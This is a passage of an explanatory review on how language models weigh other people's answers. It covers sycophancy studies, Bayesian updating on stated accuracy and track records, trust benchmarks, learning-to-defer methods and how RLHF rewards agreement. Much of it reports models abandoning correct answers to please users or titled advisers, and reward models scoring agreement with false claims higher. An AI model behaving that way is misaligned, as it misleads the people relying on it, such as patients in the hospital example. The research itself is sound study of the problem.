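| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The percentages measure how often the models switched. Guo, Yan and colleagues call switching when a model is certain "pure sycophancy" and conclude that earlier tests overestimated sycophancy by also counting uncertain cases.

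Uncertainty clearly matters, but the label "pure sycophancy" goes too far. A model can give the same answer a hundred times and still be wrong, in which case it has good reason to consider other people's answers. The main test also used a neutral prompt that asked the model to consider another option without saying that anybody believed it, so there was no user to please. Every suggestion was wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have got the best possible result. A test that records the model's answer before and after an expert disagrees can show whether it changes its answer at the right times, provided the expert is sometimes right.

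The researchers also told the models that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested the new option. On the economics questions, this made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more, even when they were certain. In GPT-5.4, it mainly affected how steeply switching rose with uncertainty. GPT-5.4's pattern is closer to what log-odds imply, because the same evidence changes a 50% belief far more than a 99% one.

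### What a stated accuracy should do

A title leaves the model to guess how accurate a person is. If the prompt states the accuracy, one can calculate how far the model should move. Suppose a question has four options and an adviser names option C. The adviser is right with probability r and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. If C is correct, the adviser names it with probability r. If C is wrong, the adviser names it with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the advice should multiply the odds of C, so the log-odds of C should change by

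log( 3r / (1 − r) )

For an adviser who is right 95% of the time, 3r/(1 − r) is 2.85/0.05 = 57, and its logarithm is 4.04. A model that first gave C a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 57 to 4, or 93%. An adviser who is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so the formula gives zero. At 5% it gives −1.85, because an adviser who is nearly always wrong provides evidence against their own answer. With two options instead of four, the 3 becomes 1 and the formula gives the ordinary log-odds used for the specialist.

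*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with this formula. Each model has about two billion parameters and reasoned through general-knowledge questions many times, with and without advice. The prompt described an "independent predictor" with a stated accuracy, and the researchers measured how much more often the models chose the predictor's answer when they had the advice.

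| Stated accuracy | Correct change in log-odds | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (guessing) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the models' shift towards the adviser's answer, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen's shift at 95% is almost exactly right only because Qwen already moved 2.70 towards an adviser who was guessing. Both models also moved towards the answer of a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0%, even though that accuracy means the answer must be wrong.

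The models did respond to a plain rejection. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was not C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. So the models could move away from an option, but a low accuracy didn't lead them to do so.

The same researchers also tested advice with no accuracy figure. A professor's answer moved Qwen by 3.86 and Gemma by 3.42, while an answer from the user's dog moved them by 2.40 and 2.08. By the formula, Gemma's shifts would be appropriate for a professor who is right 91% of the time and a dog that is right 73% of the time. A predictor that the prompt described as always right moved Gemma by only 2.10, much less than the professor did. This comparison is rough because the wording differed and the predictor test used a quarter of the questions, but it is the clearest sign in these experiments that a model can give too much weight to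 a title. Advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still moved both models 0.44 towards the suggested answer.

Training may explain some of this. In a separate experiment, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues rewarded a tiny network equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. It learned to follow the worthless source too, though less strongly. They don't claim to have shown that Qwen and Gemma acquired the habit this way. They tested only very small models, because the method needs hundreds of reasoned answers to every question, so the results may not hold for the models a hospital would use.

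### Too much weight on disagreement

A somewhat larger model did respond strongly to stated accuracy. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it another language model's answer and stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They had invented the other model, so they could make it agree or disagree with Gemma.

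Gemma lost on average 2.58 times as much confidence as Bayes' rule required when the adviser disagreed, but gained 1.1 times the required amount when the adviser agreed. For example, a model that is 80% sure should fall to 73% when an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 61%.

Gemma 3 12B should have switched to the adviser's answer only when its own confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. But when the adviser was right half the time, it switched more often than not until its confidence passed 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. In log-odds, the threshold should have risen by 0.85 between 50% and 70% accuracy, but it rose by about 2. Within this range, Gemma responded too strongly to differences in the adviser's accuracy, whereas the two smaller models responded too weakly. All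 three gave weight to an adviser who was only guessing.

These figures come from trials in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it. When Gemma could see that answer, it changed its answer after opposing advice in only 39% of trials, compared with 85% when it couldn't. Seeing its first answer made Gemma more confident in it, even when the prompt contained no new information. GPT-4o was also more likely to stick to answers it could see, and gave too much weight to disagreement.

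This complicates the earlier suggestion to give both readings to a fresh copy of the model without saying whose they are. Hiding which answer was the model's own should prevent it from keeping to that answer, but might make it accept the other reading too easily. Kumaran and colleagues did not test a copy that sees both answers without labels, so the hospital would need to test this on scored scans. The adviser in their study was another language model, and the same accuracy figure might have a different effect if it described a person.

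### Seeing past answers

A track record is better evidence of a person's accuracy than a professional title, but the model has to work out the accuracy itself. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), a study of how models judge scientific and spiritual claims, includes a test of this kind. Two villagers with no titles forecast whether a river would be high or low. The model saw a 20-week log in which one villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times, then rated the truth of new forecasts from 0 to 100.

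| Model | Extra belief in the better forecaster's new forecasts | Extra belief in their explanations of other village events |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 |

Guan doesn't calculate an ideal value for the new forecasts, but it can be roughly estimated. If high and low water are equally likely and the model starts with no view of either villager, the better forecaster's estimated accuracy is 19/22 (86%) and the other's is 11/22 (50%). The better forecaster's predictions should therefore get about 36 points more. Qwen and Sonnet came close to this, but GPT-5 and Llama gave the record only about half as much influence as they should have. Guan ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance.

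The last column, which covers natural explanations of other events in the village, such as blaming a summer fever on goat pens, matters more for a narrow advantage. Twenty good river forecasts are weak evidence that someone understands fevers, but DeepSeek and GPT-5 trusted these explanations as much as new forecasts. Only Llama mostly limited its trust in the better forecaster to forecasts. Five of the models gave the better forecaster little extra trust on spiritual explanations, at most 6 points, and Llama gave none.

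A model that generalises freely from the specialist's record on rare scans might also defer on common ones, where the specialist is worse. The hospital should therefore state which class of cases the record covers and test whether the model defers only within that class.

All six models gave less weight to the better forecaster's natural explanations when that villager credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, although the log was the same. Some of this reduction is reasonable, since a person's method is a clue to what else they may know. But the log already showed how well the method worked on the river, and nothing in the prompt confirmed that the forecaster had described it truthfully.

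### How many cases a record is worth to a model

A model also has to judge how much evidence a record contains. One head in two coin tosses and 32 heads in 64 both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but new tosses should change the first estimate much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how many observations a model treated a record as being worth. They showed the model 64 coin tosses, asked for an estimate, added 16 tosses and measured how far the estimate moved.

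Suppose 12 of the 16 new tosses are heads. Someone who gives full weight to a record of 64 earlier tosses, half of them heads, should raise the estimate from 50% to 55%. Treating those 64 tosses as if they were only 20 would raise the estimate to 61%.

Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated a list of 64 coin tosses as if it contained between 20 and 53 tosses. They treated a summary of the same tosses, which gave only the numbers of heads and tails, as if it covered between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Both the list and the summary then counted as 58 to 67 tosses.

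Some newer commercial models did better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both the list and the summary as roughly 64 tosses, though Claude had a reasoning step that the researchers couldn't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55–73% of the weight it gave the list.

For the specialist, such errors would hardly change the first estimate. With the earlier prior for an average radiologist, counting the fifty scans as 20 would give an estimated accuracy of 89.5%, and counting them as 150 would give 92.9%, compared with the correct 91.4%. The errors matter more if the specialist later starts to make mistakes on images from a new scanner, because a model that treats the record as 150 scans will lower its estimate too slowly. Asking the model to write down the updated counts before it answers is an easy precaution, although a miscount will carry through to the answer.

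These experiments used coins rather than people. They test whether a model can keep track of evidence, which is only part of deciding whom to trust.

### Choosing when to rely and when to check

Even a correct estimate of someone's accuracy isn't enough to decide what to do, because checking takes time and some mistakes do more harm than others. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a check, help the partner or take over. It can use what it learns from one decision to make the next.

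The prompt gave the rules, the starting probabilities, the ways a partner's performance could change and the cost of each action, so Chu and Huang could calculate the exact best choice at each point.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Average avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% |
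| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% |

The last column is a share of the difference in cost between the best and worst available actions. DeepSeek made the best choice at every stage less often than Gemini, but its mistakes cost less.

The models other than Sol often paid for checks they didn't need. In the 32 scenarios where the best first move was to skip the check, Sonnet bought one in 29 and Gemini in 26. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046. More than half of the needless checks would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the next decision. A hospital model would make the same mistake if it asked a second radiologist about a patient who would have a biopsy either way.

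Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 against 1.860) but would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would show whether that person was reliable, and it lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In fifteen scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol always chose the option with the lower long-run cost, Sonnet did so once and Haiku never did.

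The models mostly made these errors despite responding to the evidence. In 36 pairs of scenarios with different histories, Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice exactly when they should have. But Sonnet made the best choice in both scenarios in only 86% of the pairs. In one pair, it bought too much protection after the partner had succeeded and even more after the partner had failed.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's hidden state, given everything observed so far. This barely helped; Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. In these cases, the models' difficulty was in turning probabilities and costs into a choice.

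### Titles, numbers and fully specified problems

Sol's near-perfect result doesn't contradict the small models' errors, because Sol had a different problem to solve. It had to do a long calculation from figures in the prompt, without having to guess what "board-certified physician" implied about accuracy or decide whether the person really was one. Two-billion-parameter models failed at the much simpler step of turning a stated accuracy into a change in belief. Nobody in these experiments tested Sol with the dog, the professor or the unreliable predictor, so its success doesn't show that it would ignore an empty title.

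The results on titles come mostly from older or smaller models, and much of what those models did would be reasonable if the titles were genuine. Relying on a title becomes a problem when a model gives it more weight than better evidence. The experiments hardly test this, because Bajaj and Tiganj, like Mammen and colleagues, gave models titles without records, and Guan did the reverse.

A direct test would give a current model the same scored record under different titles. The title should still affect the model's accuracy estimate slightly. Suppose the initial estimate is 85% for a radiologist and 70% for someone with no medical title, each weighted as 20 scans. After 47 right answers in 50, the estimates should be 91.4% and 87.1%, which narrows the gap from 15 points to 4.3. If the gap stayed near 15 points, the model would not be using the record.

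Researchers have begun to train models on their partners' past answers, which may teach them to make this adjustment. Meanwhile, the hospital can use ordinary software to store the record, estimate the specialist's accuracy on rare scans and combine the two readings by the log-odds rule. The model then only has to read the scan, report a calibrated confidence and recognise whether the scan is of the rare kind.

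## Learning which cases to hand over

The hospital can give its rare scans to the specialist only because somebody has already identified them as a kind of case the specialist judges better. Often nobody has noticed where the specialist does better, which may be, for example, in judging faint shadows near old scars. A method called "learning to defer" uses software to search past cases for such patterns. For each case, the software needs the scan, the specialist's answer and the true diagnosis. From these it learns to decide whether the specialist should see a new scan.

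### Two functions and one loss

Most later work builds on the version that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out. A classifier h takes a scan x and gives a diagnosis. A second function r, the rejector, takes the same scan and gives 0 if the classifier's answer should stand, or 1 if the specialist should decide. If y is the true diagnosis and m is the specialist's answer, the loss on one scan is

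(1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [m ≠ y]

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The loss therefore counts mistakes only by whoever gave the answer. On the fifty rare scans, a rejector that keeps every scan has a total loss of 6, and one that hands them all over has a loss of 3. A rejector that handed over only the five scans that the specialist alone read correctly would have a loss of 1.

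Suppose the model's most likely diagnosis for a scan x is right with probability p(x) and the specialist is right with probability e(x). Keeping the scan has an expected loss of 1 − p(x) and handing it over has an expected loss of 1 − e(x), so the best rule is to hand over when e(x) is at least p(x). The log-odds rule for settling disagreements uses the same comparison, but here the system makes it before the specialist has spent any time on the scan.

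To include the cost of that time, the hospital can express it in mistakes. If it would spend up to 50 of the specialist's readings to avoid one mistake, each reading costs c = 1/50 = 0.02, and the system should hand over when e(x) − c ≥ p(x). Here is the rule applied to three invented scans:

| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Specialist's chance | If the specialist's time is free | If each reading costs 0.02 |
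|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97% | 85% | Keep | Keep |
| Rare, with an old scar | 80% | 94% | Hand over | Hand over |
| Rare, without a scar | 93% | 94% | Hand over | Keep |

Handing over scans like the last one would take 100 readings to avoid one mistake, twice what the hospital will pay.

The loss treats all mistakes alike, so a system can have a low total loss and still make more mistakes about one group than another. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated expert, equally accurate on both groups, had a gap of only 0.03. When a system chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. Mozannar and Sontag's own method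 did not make the gap significantly smaller than that.

### Training both parts together

A hospital could train the classifier on all its scans, train a second network to predict when the specialist is right, and hand over the scans where the specialist is more likely to be right than the classifier. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, this would produce the best rule. A more limited classifier would use some of its capacity on scans that the specialist will take anyway.

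Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 datasets, each with two groups of cases and an expert who was good at one group. The classifier could only separate diagnoses with a straight boundary. Training the classifier and the rule for handing over cases together gave 6.4 percentage points higher accuracy than training them separately, but only when the classifier ignored training cases that the expert got right. Otherwise the two approaches did about equally well.

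Joint training also helped when data were scarce. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who classified five categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, while separate training reached 62.3%.

### Handover as an extra class

Training software calculates how a slight change in each of a neural network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A count of mistakes gives no such direction, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, and when an answer does flip, the count jumps by a whole mistake.

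Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it perfectly would also produce the best decisions. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating handover as an extra class. For each scan, the network scores "disease", "clear" and "hand over", and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares q that add up to one. The system takes whichever option has the largest share. The surrogate loss is

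−ln q(y) − [m = y] · ln q(hand over)

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the true diagnosis has a large share. The second term applies only when the specialist was right, and it is small when handover has a large share.

To see why this works, take many scans like the present one. Diagnosis k is true with probability p_k, and the specialist is right with probability e. The average loss is then

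−Σ p_k ln q_k − e · ln q(hand over)

The multipliers p_k and e add up to 1 + e, and the sum is smallest when each share is proportional to its multiplier:

q_k = p_k / (1 + e), q(hand over) = e / (1 + e)

Dividing everything by 1 + e doesn't change the order, so handover has the largest share exactly when e is larger than every p_k. If the model's 80% is for disease on the rare scan with a scar, the ideal shares are 41.2% for disease, 10.3% for clear and 48.5% for handover.

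This guarantee assumes a network flexible enough to reach the ideal shares. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, cites a proof that when the available models are more restricted, minimizing the surrogate can fail to find one that makes no mistakes, even if they include one.

### Estimates above 100%

The shares also give an estimate of the specialist's accuracy on the scan, e = q / (1 − q), where q is the share for handover. In the example, the estimate is 0.485/0.515, which matches the 94%. But softmax allows q to exceed one half, which puts the estimate above 100%.

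Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the others. The system's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped the estimates at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

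This can happen without affecting the decision. In the extreme case where the specialist is always right and the model can only guess between two diagnoses, the ideal shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. A network that gives 1%, 1% and 98% also hands the scan over, but its estimate of the specialist's accuracy is 0.98/0.02, or 4,900%. That estimate would be useless to a doctor who wants to know the risk of error, or to a hospital that needs to subtract the cost of the specialist's time.

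Verma and Nalisnick's remedy, called one-versus-all, replaces the shares with a separate probability for each of three yes-or-no questions: whether the scan shows disease, whether it is clear, and whether the specialist will be right. The network turns each score g into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, but the three don't have to add up to one. The loss is the sum of the ordinary losses for the three questions, and the system still takes the option with the highest score.

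In the same experiment, the average calibration error fell to 3.0 points. Accuracy was similar to or better than the softmax method's in tests that included hate speech and skin lesions. However, the probabilities for the possible diagnoses may not form a coherent set. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others, as is often true where a specialist has a narrow advantage.

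### When more experts make the system worse

A hospital with several specialists can add a handover class for each of them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can lower the accuracy of the whole system, even though the system could ignore the extra ones.

With several experts, the softmax method's ideal share for each diagnosis is its probability divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of disease and a 20% chance of a clear scan, and every expert is right on 90% of such scans. With one expert, the two diagnoses should get shares of 42.1% and 10.5%. With twenty, they should get 4.2% and 1.1%. Disease still ranks above clear, but the network has to learn a difference of 3 percentage points instead of 32. Liu and colleagues call the result underfitting, because the classifier no longer learns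 its own task well.

One proposed method gives credit to only one expert on each training case, the one the network currently scores highest among those who answered correctly. The divisor then becomes one plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed two. The table shows the whole system's error rate as the number of experts grows.

| Images and experts | Type of loss | Original method | With one expert credited |
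|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4 → 20 simulated dog experts | Softmax | 42.74% → 48.00% | 42.10% → 41.32% |
| ImageNet, 4 → 20 simulated dog experts | One-versus-all | 45.77% → 66.56% | 42.41% → 42.25% |
| MiceBone, 2 → 8 real annotators | Softmax | 15.17% → 16.72% | 15.23% → 13.35% |
| MiceBone, 2 → 8 real annotators | One-versus-all | 14.91% → 16.72% | 14.06% → 13.03% |
| Chaoyang, 2 → 8 real annotators | Softmax | 1.32% → 3.35% | 1.22% → 2.04% |
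| Chaoyang, 2 → 8 real annotators | One-versus-all | 1.51% → 2.48% | 1.46% → 1.02% |

The remedy worked in most of these tests, though on Chaoyang the softmax version still got worse as the number of experts grew. The explanation seems incomplete, because one-versus-all probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, yet that method deteriorated most on ImageNet. Training one network to predict both twenty experts and the right answer may also leave less capacity for the answer.

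In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out a risk in crediting only one expert. With softmax, raising one expert's share lowers the shares of all the others, even those who were also right. An expert who starts slightly ahead can stay ahead just because of that early lead, and the system may never learn when to use a rare specialist.

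Their alternative keeps softmax for the diagnoses and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output. It preserved rare specialists in their artificial datasets. It also did better than the original softmax loss in all 36 matched comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

### Adding a handover rule to a finished model

A hospital that has bought a finished model, or uses a language model that is too expensive to retrain, can still train a separate handover rule. As before, the best rule is to hand over a case when the specialist's expected loss is at least c lower than this particular model's.

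The easiest method is to hand over a case whenever the model's confidence is low, but this ignores what the specialist is good at. Another method is to train a small network to predict the difference in accuracy between the model and the specialist on each case. The network learns from past cases, each scored +1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the specialist was right, and 0 otherwise. On the fifty rare scans, 43 of the scores would be 0.

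Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give each past case two weights instead. One is smaller if the model did badly, and the other is smaller if the expert did. With right-or-wrong scoring and the setting from their main experiments, a mistake would reduce a weight from 1 to e^(−2), or about 0.14. A small network then learns to distinguish the cases weighted for the model from those weighted for the expert. Its score for a new case shows which group the case resembles more. The hospital can change the cutoff on this score to hand over more or fewer cases, for example when the specialist is on holiday, without retraining the network.

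On clean data, this method did about as well as the alternatives. It usually came first or second when the researchers added wrong labels, made some classes rare or used specialised experts. With a specialised expert, handing over low-confidence cases did very badly on skin images, while predicting the difference did well on those images but failed on a set of tissue images. Every "expert" was another image-recognition network, usually a larger one, rather than a person.

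### Experts whose accuracy changes

These methods assume that the specialist's accuracy on a given kind of scan stays the same, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If accuracy changes over time, the best rule compares the model's accuracy with the specialist's at that moment.

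Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy over 50 images followed curves taken from three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. They compared ordinary learning to defer with a version that used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases. This version could learn how accuracy usually changed during a session, and it received feedback after each handover on whether the expert had been right.

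| System | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Version that tracks time | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| The same version without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Removing the feedback made little difference, so most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from that pattern. The researchers also replayed each annotator's 200 actual answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance.

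In a test on chest X-rays, tracking time raised the system's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random image with a given finding higher than a random image without it. Mou and colleagues simulated the expert, basing the pattern of fatigue on a study of radiologists but exaggerating the drift to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital could be much smaller.

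The system gets feedback only on cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired specialist, it may not find out that the specialist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional handovers to check for this. If the specialist keeps reading some scans separately for the record, the hospital will have this information anyway.

The available experts can also change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps learning as experts come and go, and proves limits on how much it loses while learning.

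### Experts with a queue

A fixed cost of 0.02 per reading is too simple if the specialist has a queue, because each new case also delays the next ones. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can send questions to experts with limited time. Their best rule hands over when

(cost of a wrong answer) × (1 − the model's accuracy) > cost of adding a case to the queue

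The model's accuracy here means how often it is right at its current level of confidence. That confidence can be measured, for example, by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The drawbacks of deferring, on the right, include the expert's time and the longer wait for later cases.

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and adding a case to the queue counts as a loss of 0.05 when the queue is empty and 0.15 when it is long. If experts are always right, as Saketos and colleagues assume, the system should hand over a case when the model's chance of being right is below 95% with an empty queue or below 85% with a long one. For a specialist who is right 94% of the time, these cutoffs fall to 89% and 79%. The rare scan on which the model has an 80% chance of being right should then go to the specialist when the queue is empty but stay with the model when it is long.

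The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from answers an expert has reviewed. If the first few reviewed answers happen to be right, a system that relies on a simple average could stop sending answers for review, and it would then have no new data to correct its estimate.

Saketos and colleagues prevent this with a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. By their formula, if a system is planned for 50,000 questions, 100 right answers out of 100 count as evidence of only 88% accuracy. Early on, the experts therefore have to review many answers that turn out to be right. But the researchers prove that the total extra loss from learning grows much more slowly than the number of questions. In the worst case, quadrupling the number of questions roughly doubles this loss.

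They tested the method with Qwen language models on mathematics and medical exam questions. On 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping the cost down when they were slower.

Sometimes an expert needs more information as well as more time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to choose both the expert and what to send them. Suppose one radiologist misreads 10% of a certain kind of scan without the surgical notes and 4% with them, and fetching the notes counts as 0.02 mistakes per scan. Another radiologist misreads 8% with or without the notes. The second radiologist is the better choice if no notes are sent, but the first with the notes is better still, with a total of 0.06 against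 0.08.

### The data these methods need

Learning to defer requires many cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce the number needed. They had 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without expert answers and 5,000 with them. They simulated the expert's answers from those of real crowdworkers. One network learned from the 5,000 images where the expert made mistakes, then predicted where the expert would make them on the rest. The system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for the expert alone and 95.1% for a system that compared separately trained confidence estimates.

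Even 5,000 cases is a hundred times the number of rare scans in the hospital's record. A neural network trained on that record could easily fit accidental features of the seven disputed scans, so the hospital should keep the simpler rule of comparing the model's confidence with the specialist's accuracy on rare scans.

Training requires more queries as the number of experts grows, because the standard method asks every expert about every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks at most one expert per case, and only when the deferral rules still under consideration differ enough about that expert. In the paper's experiments, this method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

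The true answers can be harder to get than the expert's. If the hospital takes no biopsy, it can't calculate the loss for either the system or the expert. For some work, such as advising a client on whether to settle a lawsuit, nobody may ever find out whether the other choice would have been better. Using the expert's own answer as the truth would count the expert as right in every case, and the system would learn to hand everything over.

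In all these experiments, the experts were simulations, other networks or people whose answers researchers had recorded earlier, so nobody received a case because a system had chosen to hand it over. A specialist who gets only scans that are hard for the model might tire sooner, or start to expect disease on every scan. Their accuracy could then differ from their accuracy in the data the system learned from, so Mou and colleagues say their method needs testing with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

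## Training a language model to weigh a person's record

Learning-to-defer systems usually need many scored answers from each expert. A language model keeps getting input from new people, so it needs the more general skill of judging from anyone's record how far to move towards their answer. Developers don't usually train models to do this, and some standard training can push a model towards agreeing with everyone.

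### How a reward for approval becomes a habit of agreeing

A developer starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning). Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to score replies as those people would, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

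Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree more with users' false claims. In the idealised version they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones.

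Suppose every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, and β is 1. Training then adds 1 to the log-odds of agreeing. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training now agrees 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time rises only to 2.7%. The bonus increases false agreement most where the model was unsure, which is also where good advice would help it most.

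On a yes-or-no question, adding 1 to the log-odds of a person's answer is correct if that person is right 73% of the time. The model should add 2.75 for the specialist, who is right 94% of the time, and nothing for a visitor who is guessing, but a bonus for agreement adds the same amount for both.

The bonus comes from the people who rate the replies, who may prefer a reply that supports the user or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sharing the mistake matters most when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

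To see how common the bonus for agreement is, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the rest, choosing this way made agreement less common.

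Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing replies that would keep agreement from rising above the base model's level. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires the developer to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably. Even if it worked, it would only remove the bonus for agreeing, without teaching the model whose claims to believe.

Human approval can't be the only cause, because some of the problem appears before anyone rates a reply. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished ones. The base models already moved further towards a professor's answer than towards that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected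 without giving a reason. Every further-trained version that the researchers could compare with its base model gave way more often, including one with only supervised fine-tuning. Later training on people's preferences reduced the problem in that model's family, but in another family the problem grew at every stage.

Several finished models gave up high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones when the user named a different answer in a second message. The same models were swayed much less when the user's opinion came with the original question. A developer who tested only this case could wrongly conclude that the models resist user pressure.

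### Training in both directions

Training a model to keep its answer when a user objects can also stop it from accepting corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus rejected many valid corrections. Prompts that warned models against agreeing with users also made them less likely to follow trustworthy sources.

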